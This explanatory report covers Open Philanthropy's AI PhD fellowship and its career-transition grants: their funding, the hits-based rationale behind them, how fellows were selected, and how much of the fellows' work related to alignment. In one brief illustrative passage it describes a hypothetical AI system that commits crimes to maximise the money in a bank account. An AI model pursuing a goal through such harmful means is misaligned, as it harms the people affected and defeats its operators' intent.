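# Open Philanthropy's AI PhD fellowship and career-transition grants: how people were chosen and what they went on to do

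## What are the two programmes, and who pays for them?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship and "career development and transition funding" are two grant programmes of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The fellowship supported doctoral students in artificial intelligence and machine learning, with one class chosen each year from 2018 to 2022. Transition grants, which are still open to applicants, go to people at any career stage who want to help reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and from engineered or natural pandemics. Both programmes fund individuals, often before they have done any safety research.

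### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, less than a year before it made its first fellowship awards. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and by late 2025 the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said in a press release that day that it changed its name because it had shifted from working mainly with one donor to advising several (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

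Good Ventures is still the main source of money. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) called it Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and Berger put the contribution of all other donors at a little over $200 million of that. The partnership has since grown. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced a joint $3.5 billion pledge for global health on 30 November 2026.

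The grant records often use the word "recommended" because Open Philanthropy investigated a grant and recommended a sum, which a donor then supplied. Good Ventures lists fellowship classes and the transition grants on its own website, so the money comes from the fortune of Tuna and Moskovitz. The one exception in the records is the 2022 fellowship class, where a second funder shared the cost of five students.

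Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and its spending has risen steeply since. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The two programmes are small by comparison. The five fellowship classes cost about $8.7 million in total, roughly a fortieth of what Coefficient Giving committed to the same portfolio in August 2026 alone.

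The programmes also belong to different parts of the organisation. Open Philanthropy filed the fellowship under "potential risks from advanced AI", its programme on the dangers of very capable systems. It filed the transition grants under work to enlarge the community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines these risks as ones that could cause severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale. A transition grant can therefore be unrelated to AI, and the totals further down include some that are.

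### Alignment, safety, capabilities and field-building

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Smitha Milli, whom Open Philanthropy chose as a fellow in 2019, was working on systems that learn what users want from their behaviour. This is hard because people act inconsistently and make mistakes, so a system that treats every action as evidence of a preference will learn the wrong preferences. Milli was looking for ways to infer what people want despite their errors.

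AI safety is the wider field of reducing serious harm from AI. Besides alignment, it covers robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in conditions unlike its training), the evaluation of dangerous abilities, and governance (the laws, policies and company rules around AI). Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow, had worked on robustness, showing that one program could make another fail while appearing to act at random.

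Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Aidan Gomez, a fellow in the 2019 class, was pursuing methods for scaling single neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. That would ordinarily count as capabilities research. The boundary is not sharp, since a more reliable system is usually also more useful, and much machine learning work could go under either heading.

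Both programmes are field-building, which means spending intended to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than to buy a particular piece of research. Coefficient Giving's general argument for funding AI safety is that companies benefit from greater capability immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on others.

### What the fellowship paid for

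In the United States, doctoral students in machine learning rarely pay their own way. Their department or supervisor covers the cost, usually in return for work. According to the University of Oregon's *Funding and Research Support*, most doctoral students in its computer science department hold research fellowships, funded by grants from federal agencies and industry sponsors, and others teach. George Mason University gives every full-time student admitted to its computer science doctorate a teaching assistantship or a fellowship, and its professors hire more research assistants from their own grants. Students can also win outside awards. The University of Chicago's *Degree programs* page lists more than a dozen for students of machine learning and related subjects, including fellowships from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and the National Science Foundation.

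A student strong enough to win the Open Phil AI Fellowship would thus probably have had a funded place without it. But a student funded by a professor's grant may have to work on the professor's project, and a teaching post takes time. An outside fellowship removes or at least loosens these restrictions. In its current rules for transition grants, Coefficient Giving lists both as reasons why a student who already has funding might need more.

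The fellowship's terms were generous and hardly changed across the surviving calls for applications. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, payment of tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year in research support. Full-time doctoral students in any country, working on any AI topic, could apply. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so an incoming student could expect five years and a third-year student about three. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, lists the same annual amounts for up to five years and adds the possibility of renewal. Fellows could spend the research money on travel and equipment. Bergal also invited applications from students who already had funding, if the mission and the community of fellows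 appealed to them.

The fellowship was meant to provide more than a stipend. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to learn about one another's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. It set no research agenda and gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable.

Students in any country were eligible, but 30 of the 41 fellows whom Open Philanthropy named over five years were studying or about to study at American universities. Of those 30, 23 were at Berkeley or Stanford. The other 11 fellows were in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada, including four at Oxford.

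### What transition grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a programme that pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral posts, professional certificates, online courses and time to explore career options. Like the fellowship, it is open to applicants in any country, but it has no fixed stipend, yearly class or set length, and applicants propose their own budgets. Coefficient Giving's examples of people it would consider include a final-year undergraduate who wants a doctorate in machine learning to work on AI risk, a senior engineer from an AI company who wants six months to study the field and look for a role in it, and a software engineer taking three months to qualify for work in information security. Someone going to law school with a view to government work could also apply. The programme is meant for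 people who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts what they can do. It was previously called early-career funding, which Open Philanthropy offered to people at the start of their careers, primarily for graduate study. Open Philanthropy also ran a separate biosecurity scholarship, which the present programme has absorbed.

### The sums, year by year

The fellowship figures below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, and the number of fellows comes from its page on each class. The last two rows are earlier and later versions of the same running total, so adding them would double-count.

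| Programme | Period | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowship | 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| PhD fellowship | 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| PhD fellowship | 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| PhD fellowship | 2021 | 5 names | $1,000,000 |
| PhD fellowship | 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |
| PhD fellowship, all classes | 2018–2022 | 41 names | $8,710,000 |
| Early-career funding | February 2021 | not listed | $1,766,373 |
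| Early-career funding | February 2022 | not listed | $4,830,145 |
| Transition grants | 2022–2024 (as of April 2025) | not listed | $6,725,013 |
| Transition grants | 2022–2025 (as of June 2025) | not listed | $7,486,651 |

All the fellowship amounts are estimates, because Open Philanthropy committed to pay future years' tuition, in several currencies, before universities had set their fees. It warned that it might revise the amounts, and evidently did so for the first class. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,135,000 for the seven fellows of 2018, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page now lists $1,245,000.

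The sources conflict more seriously on the 2021 figures. Open Philanthropy's page for that year describes a grant of about $1,000,000 to four researchers but names five: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures lists five researchers and about $1,300,000. Neither page explains the difference. Counting five fellows for 2021, the five classes total 41 fellows. The average grant per fellow is about $212,000 using Open Philanthropy's 2021 sum, or about $220,000 using Good Ventures'.

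Both averages are lower than one would expect from the terms. The stipend and research money come to $250,000 over five years, before tuition. Part of the gap must be because some students were well into their degrees when they won the award and had fewer years left to fund. Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year. The mix of students varied from class to class, as did the cost per fellow, which ranged from about $291,000 in 2019 to about $167,000 in 2022.

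Cost-sharing also lowered the 2022 figure. Five of that year's eleven fellows also held Vitalik Buterin fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and Open Philanthropy split the cost of those five equally with the institute. The two awards were easy to combine because the institute offers nearly identical terms: tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. If the $1,840,000 covers only Open Philanthropy's share, and if the eleven students each cost about the same, the full cost of a 2022 fellow was around $216,000. That is close to the average for the whole programme, so the 2022 award was probably no less generous.

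The 2020 class was the largest that Open Philanthropy paid for alone, with ten fellows at about $230,000 each.

Alongside the first class of fellows, Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant in 2018 of about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers, to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel while they studied for their degrees. It described the grant as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety. The table omits this grant, which was discretionary and made outside the fellowship competition.

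The transition grants are harder to add up because the later records use a different name and give a running total instead of the amount for a single round. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* entry for February 2021 is for $1,766,373 over two years, and the February 2022 entry of the same title is nearly three times as large. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy put the running total at $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024. By June, Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* entry listed $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025.

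It is unclear whether the running total includes the February 2022 round, since both cover that year. The grants in the table come to about $9.3 million if it does and about $14.1 million if it does not. Even the higher sum is incomplete. Coefficient Giving dates the first grant to one recipient, the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, to early 2020, a year before the first round in the table. Open Philanthropy listed the biosecurity scholarships separately, at $2,426,491 in 2022 and $352,312 in 2023.

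The transition programme has cost at least as much as the fellowship, and perhaps 1.5 times as much or more, but the two totals cover different things. The fellowship money went to 41 publicly named people, all in AI. Open Philanthropy did not say, alongside any of the transition sums, how many people shared the money or how much of it went to careers in AI rather than other risks.

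## Why fund people instead of research plans?

Most research funders ask scientists to propose a question, a method and a budget, and reviewers decide whether the work is worth paying for. Open Philanthropy did not hold its fellows to such a plan, although it hoped they would make progress on a particular problem. Its reasons go back to the year before the first class of fellows.

### Dewey's case for starting with students

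Daniel Dewey gave most of the reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk from his time as the programme officer who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. He began with "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. A good outcome seemed much likelier to him if researchers and policy experts had already worked on the problem for years and criticised one another's ideas than if it took the world by surprise when few people had spent their careers thinking about the consequences. The plan was therefore to build the research and policy fields in advance.

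Building a field also gave the funder something to measure. A funder cannot replay the long-run course of civilisation to see which grants helped. The growth of a field shows up much sooner, and Dewey wanted to track it to learn which kinds of grant made a difference. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal. A field can add people without reducing the risk, for instance if they work on the wrong problems.

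Dewey was much more confident about technical alignment than about strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as AI advances. No academic discipline trained people for strategy, and he said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build that field. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills for alignment but lacked a research community. Students needed professors to supervise them, professors needed interested students, and both needed workshops where they could meet.

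Until then Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors, including through large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. A fellowship would pay students directly. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students, because they would have started thinking about the problem early and had more opportunity to explore. He also thought doctoral students were among the best people to fund even if transformative AI came soon, because they already had much of the technical training and could start working on alignment immediately.

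The dates partly support this last claim. A student who began a doctorate in 2018 would normally finish around 2023, thirteen years before the end of Dewey's window, and could publish useful work along the way. But an experienced engineer could switch even faster, so the argument favours technically trained people in general at least as much as students.

Dewey was "quite bullish" on the fellowship, but Open Philanthropy had never run one and he expected the first attempts to be "experimental and iterative". He wasn't worried that alignment might prove easier than expected, since the result would be a field that was less needed than people had feared. He did not discuss the worse possibility that the fellowship might help talented students make AI more capable without making it safer. When an audience member asked about slowing AI down, he doubted that capabilities and safety were two separate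 technologies in a race, because much safety research requires some capability.

### The broad mandate

Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with an interest in the long-term effects of AI, but it did not require them to promise an alignment project and left the direction to them. When it announced the 2018 class, it wrote that fellows should ultimately act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI, wording that allowed for work outside alignment and even outside research.

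The fellowship page did suggest topics, which Open Philanthropy gathered from machine learning researchers, including its advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Many of the topics involved reward learning, which means training systems to learn goals too complex to write down. To illustrate the danger of simple goals, Open Philanthropy described a system that commits crimes to maximise the money in a bank account. Other topics concerned reliability in situations unlike those in training, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. These were all examples, and Open Philanthropy expected fellows to find directions it had not listed.

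Open Philanthropy's profiles of the 2021 class describe varied research goals. Collin Burns hoped to make AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned with human values, and Tan Zhi-Xuan was studying how to infer people's goals. Meena Jagadeesan was working on the incentives that automated decisions create for the people subject to them. Jared Quincy Davis wanted to apply advances in machine learning much more widely to accelerate technological progress. If Open Philanthropy had been judging research plans, a concern about the pace of AI might well have made it hesitate over Davis's.

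Open Philanthropy had worked quite differently with professors. Dewey described those grants as personal and hands-on, because the funder's research interests were unusual and hard to explain, and finding suitable projects took long conversations. Students who chose their own research might never arrive at the same problems. Open Philanthropy was counting on the community of fellows to help them do so, which may be why its 2021 call for applications welcomed students who already had funding.

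A mandate this broad makes most sense when the funder does not know which research will matter, and in 2017 nobody did. Dewey had met some researchers who expected alignment to be solved as a normal part of making AI useful, and others who saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach. A five-year plan written in 2018 would have predated GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that redirected much of the field in 2020. By 2025 the funder, Coefficient Giving, had firmer views. Its request for proposals on technical AI safety that year steered applicants towards topics marked with a star and warned of a high bar for those marked with a dagger. This approach is much closer to funding research plans, and by then the funder had not chosen a class of fellows for three years.

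### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy's general theory of giving also made it comfortable with loose terms and frequent failure. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained the theory in an April 2016 post on "hits-based giving". He suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, and make up for a large number of failures. He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and Karnofsky regarded them as equally promising. Open Philanthropy would even support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the potential gain was large enough. At a research event in June 2017, he called this approach a consistent theme of all its work (transcript in Open Philanthropy,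 2017).

Karnofsky drew partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which is widely credited with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was by one historian's account the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take risks like these because they don't have to satisfy shareholders or voters. Venture capitalists work similarly, backing many companies that fail for each one that makes their fortune.

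The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember the successes and forget similar bets that came to nothing. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that he had not searched a huge field for his examples, since each donor would have been on a fairly short list of the prominent philanthropists in their area. That helps a little, but it does not show how often such bets fail. Eight months later, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done.

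The preference for people over plans comes from a separate principle in Karnofsky's post. Where possible, he wrote, a funder should support strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out plans the funder happens to like. Decisions then rest with those who understand the problem best. The Rockefeller and McCormick examples don't support this preference, because both funders backed research with a definite goal, and a funder can accept a 90% chance of failure on a project as easily as on a person.

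The fellowship followed this principle closely but fit some of the others less well. Karnofsky's ideal grant went to someone whose unusual approach few others appreciated, and he was wary of anything that another funder might readily support. The first fellows were already well recognized. According to Open Philanthropy's profiles of the 2018 class, Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Both had won best-paper awards at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Many institutions would have paid such people to do machine learning, so the neglected opportunity, if there was one, was to interest them in the risks.

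The funder has since revised its theory. The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still allows for individual researchers with speculative ideas and for grants that achieve nothing. But Coefficient Giving now looks for people with strong track records, because it believes past performance predicts future results. It declines to fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It also suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic, and treats this as a possible reason to prefer safer grants. The fellowship's original terms would be harder to defend under these rules, because a first-year student has little past performance to judge and success is hard to define for a fellow who may work on anything.

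### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder can make ten grants of $200,000. It could fund ten modest research projects, each certain to produce 1 unit of value, or ten people, of whom nine contribute nothing and one does work worth 30 units. The projects would produce 10 units in total and the people 30, so funding people would be three times as effective even though nine of the ten grants would fail.

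The result depends on valuing outstanding work at 30 units. If it is worth only 5, the projects produce twice as much. With one success in ten, funding people is better only if an outstanding researcher achieves more than ten times as much as a modest project. More generally, funding people is better when *p* × *V* is greater than *v*, where *p* is the chance that a given person does outstanding work, *V* is the value of that work and *v* is the value of a modest project that costs the same.

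The table gives the expected value of funding ten people under different assumptions. The ten projects produce 10 units in every case.

| Value of outstanding work | If 1 person in 10 does it | If 1 person in 50 does it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 5 | 1 |
| 10 units | 10 | 2 |
| 30 units | 30 | 6 |
| 100 units | 100 | 20 |

Nobody knows the value of outstanding work in advance, and a funder who believes in hits will tend to assume it is large. The success rate is easier to study, but hard to estimate from so few people. If each fellow has an independent one-in-ten chance of doing outstanding work, a class of ten has about a 35% chance of including nobody who does. If the chance is one in fifty, a funder could support 41 people, as many as the fellowship named in five years, and still have a 44% chance of finding no one. A single disappointing class or a single star would therefore be weak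 evidence of whether the approach works.

The example is also biased toward funding people, because it gives projects no chance of a breakthrough. If each project had the same one-in-ten chance of producing 30 units, the advantage of funding people would disappear. A funder who prefers people has to believe that a capable person is more likely to do outstanding work with freedom than with a fixed plan. The funder should also count only work that would not have happened without the grant.

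### Evidence from established scientists

The best-known test of whether freedom helps comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American philanthropy, with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Hughes appointed people for several years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. The NIH's standard grants had shorter review cycles, were tied to specific proposals and were hard to renew if the project failed.

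Because Hughes chooses scientists who are already exceptional, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the prize-winners so that the two groups had similar earlier records, then examined how each group's output changed. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than even their least-cited earlier work. An increase in both successes and failures is what one would expect if freedom encourages scientists to take risks.

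But the comparison was not a randomised experiment, and the Hughes selectors may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. On the science blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón called the effect "perhaps too good to be true". He also questioned whether the model would work beyond a narrow elite, and noted that Azoulay has the same doubt.

One NIH institute has since tried something similar. It offers a five-year grant that does not bind scientists to aims fixed in advance, where the equivalent standard grant lasted four years. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of physician-scientists, links this programme to a first independent award one or two years earlier and a renewal rate of nearly 80%. There was no matched comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the flexible terms.

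All of these scientists were well into their careers, which makes them a weak guide to first-year doctoral students. Hughes investigators ran their own laboratories and had published for years, so the institute could choose them on their record. Even people who want to fund scientists rather than projects usually want a record to go by. *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* (2016) proposes funding scientists in this way, and judging newly independent ones by what they achieved as graduate students and postdocs. Six of the seven 2018 fellows were already doctoral students, so they had part of such a record at most. The seventh, Michael Janner, was due to receive his bachelor's degree the month after Open Philanthropy made the award.

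Research on doctoral admissions suggests that the best students are hard to identify at this stage. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports that scores on the GRE, a standard American admissions test, did not help to predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish the doctorate, publish more papers as first author or win a fellowship. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) reports that grades, test scores and interviews at the University of North Carolina did not distinguish the most productive students from the least, but recommendation letters did to some extent. Both studies cover only admitted students, so the scores may still have been useful for ruling out weaker applicants, but a fellowship for the very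 best students has to choose among people who would all have been admitted.

A student also has less freedom than a Hughes investigator. Someone who brings their own stipend still needs a supervisor's time, and will usually get more of it by working on something that interests the supervisor. The outcome that Azoulay and colleagues measured is also a problem, because a fellow could write several of the most-cited papers in machine learning and contribute nothing to alignment.

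### Were the fellows safety researchers?

In 2019 an anonymous poster on an online forum proposed scholarships for doctoral students who were already committed to AI safety. The poster wrote that funders supported several narrower groups of early-career researchers, including the Open Phil AI fellows. The poster argued that the worldwide pool of safety-minded doctoral students included those groups and was not much weaker on average, so if the narrower groups were worth funding, the wider pool was too.

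Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, replied that this description of the fellows was wrong because they were mostly not early-career safety researchers. She also objected to the reasoning about averages, since a large group can be much weaker overall than a strong subgroup within it. She did not set out the full case for the fellowship. The anonymous author answered that if Open Philanthropy did not expect the fellows to do safety research, the reason for funding them was apparently quite different, and left them out of the comparison. The author still maintained that safety students at universities ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth compared well with the other groups, such as the computer science scholars at Oxford.

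The 2018 profiles support Olsson's account. Aditi Raghunathan was trying to make machine learning provably reliable, Felix Berkenkamp was working on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong wanted to explain how neural networks work internally. All three subjects were close to Open Philanthropy's suggested topics. The other four fellows were working on methods for inference and optimisation, models of how people learn language, flexible problem-solving and strategic games.

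The anonymous author was right that this calls for a different justification, but went further than Olsson, who said that most fellows were not safety researchers. That leaves open whether Open Philanthropy expected them to become safety researchers later. Dewey's talk suggests that it did, at least for some of them, since he planned to find students with the right skills and get them thinking about alignment as early as possible. On this reading, the fellowship was meant to recruit talented people to a problem that most had not yet taken up.

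Recruiting people to safety work adds another uncertain step to the bet. In the invented example, one person in ten did outstanding work on the problem itself. Suppose instead that one in ten does outstanding work of some kind, and that three in ten of those choose to work on safety. The success rate falls to three in a hundred, so the outstanding work must be worth more than 33 modest projects rather than ten. Students on the proposed safety scholarships would already have been committed to safety, so a funder would have been betting mainly on their ability. Open Philanthropy also made a few bets of that sort. In 2018 it supported two students outside the fellowship as part of an effort to back "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", but it committed nearly eight times as much to that year's fellows.

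Distinguished careers alone therefore don't show that the fellowship worked, because Open Philanthropy chose people who were likely to do well in machine learning anyway. A fellow who became a leading researcher on an unrelated subject would count as a failure for the program. The transition grants are closer to the anonymous author's proposal, because applicants must already want to work on reducing catastrophic risk.

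## How were the PhD fellows chosen, and why did the classes stop?

Open Philanthropy announced all five classes with the same four criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of one's research. Any competitive fellowship in machine learning would look for the first two. Careful reasoning is a less common criterion, and the class announcements do not define it.

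The criterion about long-term impacts set the fellowship apart. It required an interest in the subject but no previous work on it, so a student who had worked only on poker or language could meet it by persuading Open Philanthropy that they wanted to turn to the larger consequences of AI. The wording also varied between calls for applications. The 2020 call, as UCSB GradPost reproduced it, left out careful reasoning and asked for an interest in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. A year later Open Philanthropy invited students who wanted to make AI's long-term impacts "a focus of their work", a looser condition than making them a central focus of their research.

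Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow, said in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* that science had often outpaced people's ability to use new technology ethically. She wanted to make neural networks easier to understand so that people could find their failures, such as systems that reproduce human biases. She also hoped to reduce AI's risks by encouraging a more diverse group of people to develop it. These concerns are about AI's large-scale effects, but they differ from the civilisation-wide risks that led Open Philanthropy to fund the field. Fong may have written something different in her application, but her account suggests that Open Philanthropy did not require fellows to share its view of the danger.

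### What applicants sent in, and who judged it

Open Philanthropy set an application deadline of 25 October in 2019, and the next two rounds also closed in the last week of October. It announced the awards for those two rounds the following April, so selection took about six months.

Applicants needed letters of recommendation, which in 2021 were due a week after the application. Asking for them was sensible, given what Hall and colleagues found about doctoral admissions. Open Philanthropy sent a notice to the women in machine learning list two weeks before the 2021 deadline, especially encouraging women and minorities to apply.

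In the surviving calls and class announcements, Open Philanthropy did not explain whether it interviewed finalists, whether outside researchers read the applications, or how it weighed an excellent publication record against a weak interest in AI's long-term effects. The announcements also don't include the names or number of students who narrowly missed selection. Outsiders therefore cannot compare those students with the fellows, which would be the most direct way to find out what the fellowship changed.

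In its announcements, Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey as the grant investigator for the 2018, 2019 and 2021 classes, and Dewey and Catherine Olsson as joint investigators for 2020. It named nobody for 2022.

Open Philanthropy said that for its grants in general, the investigator talks to the possible recipient, asks for written materials, consults other people and then writes up the case for colleagues to discuss, though the process varied a good deal. If Dewey followed it for the fellowship, he would have spoken to each finalist at least once. He must have eliminated most applicants from their written applications, because talking to 400 people for half an hour each would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

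### Selection rates

The fellowship was very hard to win, and it became harder as more students heard of it.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | under 3.9% |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | under 4.6% |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 2.7% |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | unknown |

Across the first four classes, Open Philanthropy chose 30 fellows from more than 1,130 applications, though some students may have applied in more than one year. Open Philanthropy wrote that the 2021 class had four members but listed five. If four is correct, that year's acceptance rate falls to 1.0%.

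Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the class grew by only two fellows. In 2021 there were slightly more applicants than the year before, but half as many fellows. Open Philanthropy evidently had no fixed number of places. It may have found fewer students in 2021 who met its standard, or had less money or staff time for the programme.

The number of applicants is missing for 2022, the year of the largest class. If about 400 people applied again, the acceptance rate would have been 2.8%, close to the 2020 rate. Matching the 2021 rate would have required more than 870 applicants.

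The acceptance rate of 1% or 2% was low partly because so many people were eligible. Many applicants may have had little interest in AI's long-term effects and simply wanted a generous stipend. Open Philanthropy had plenty of people to choose from, but the figures don't show how many were serious candidates on all four criteria.

### Universities, supervisors and prizes

In practice, selecting for academic excellence mostly meant choosing students from a few departments. Three-quarters of the 41 fellows were at four universities. Berkeley had twelve, Stanford eleven, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oxford four each. The others were at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Cambridge, Toronto, the Max Planck Institute in Germany and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL.

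Some professors also supervised more than one fellow. Moritz Hardt at Berkeley supervised four, usually with a colleague, and Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, supervised three each. Meena Jagadeesan, in the 2021 class, had all three as advisers. Ten other professors had two fellows each, among them Percy Liang at Stanford and David Krueger at Cambridge. Chris Maddison, a fellow from the first class, was co-supervising Dami Choi at Toronto when she won the award in 2020.

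This clustering may have arisen because strong students go to well-known supervisors, because students hear about awards from others in their group, or because a letter from a professor the selectors know counts for more. Open Philanthropy did not release the universities of unsuccessful applicants, so it is impossible to tell whether Berkeley students had a higher success rate or only applied more often.

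Most fellows already had a doctoral record to judge. Only six of the 41 had not yet started their PhDs, one each in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and three in 2022. Undergraduates could win, but they competed with people who had published for several years and, in some cases, worked at the leading companies. Four of the ten fellows in the 2020 class had spent time at Google.

More fellows in the early classes had won prizes for their papers. Besides Maddison and Noam Brown, who had awards from NIPS, Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz in the 2019 class had won a 2018 best-paper award at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. No biography from 2020 onwards lists a prize for a paper. Later fellows had other distinctions (Clare Lyle was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship, and Jesse Mu had been a Churchill scholar at Cambridge), but Open Philanthropy seems to have relied less on people whom the field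 had already singled out.

Open Philanthropy invited students who already had funding to apply, and it did choose some fellows with other support. Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind as well as a student, and Fong thanked the Rhodes Trust alongside Open Philanthropy.

In each class announcement from 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy said it planned to hold regular gatherings. It left the plan out in 2022, though it still wrote that it wanted to foster a community. None of the announcements reports on a past gathering, so they don't show whether a community formed.

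### How many fellows were already working on alignment?

The official biographies show roughly how close each fellow was to alignment research when Open Philanthropy chose them. The narrow count below includes fellows whose biographies give aligning AI with people's values or intentions, learning what people value or prefer, or making AI safe as a subject or aim of their own research. The wide count adds fellows who were working on robustness, reliability or interpretability. Work on fairness alone does not qualify a fellow for either count.

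| Class | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 2019 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 2020 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2021 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2022 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All classes | 15 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The narrow count includes one fellow from 2018, Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn without exceeding physical limits. This is safety in the engineering sense, and a stricter rule would exclude everyone in that first class. From 2019, the count includes Smitha Milli, who was trying to make systems "more value-aligned", and Siddharth Karamcheti, who wanted to build agents that act safely around people. From 2020, it includes Dan Hendrycks, who was designing tests of whether a model shares human values, and Leqi Liu, who was inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. From 2021, it includes Collin Burns and Tan Zhi-Xuan.

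By 2022, fellows commonly described their research in terms of alignment. Erik Jenner wanted methods that would still work on "arbitrarily powerful future AI systems". Lauro Langosco gave alignment as his primary research interest and defined it much as Open Philanthropy might have. Zhijing Jin divided her work on language models into "outer" alignment, which means choosing the right goal for a system, and "inner" alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that goal. The other five are Adam Gleave, Cassidy Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen, Johannes Treutlein and Usman Anwar.

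Some of these decisions could go the other way. The count leaves out Ethan Perez, a 2020 fellow who was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot answer themselves. That is close to a central problem in alignment, since people cannot easily correct a system on matters they do not understand, but his biography does not mention this connection. The count also leaves out Qian Huang, a 2022 fellow who wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, because she was not writing about values or safety. Including both would raise the figures to three of ten for 2020 and nine of eleven for 2022.

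The last class, in 2022, was more focused on alignment at entry than the first, in 2018, at least as the fellows described themselves, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Nine of the 18 fellows in those two classes are in the narrow count. Dividing the 18 biographies at random into groups of seven and eleven would put at most one of those nine in the group of seven about 2.5% of the time.

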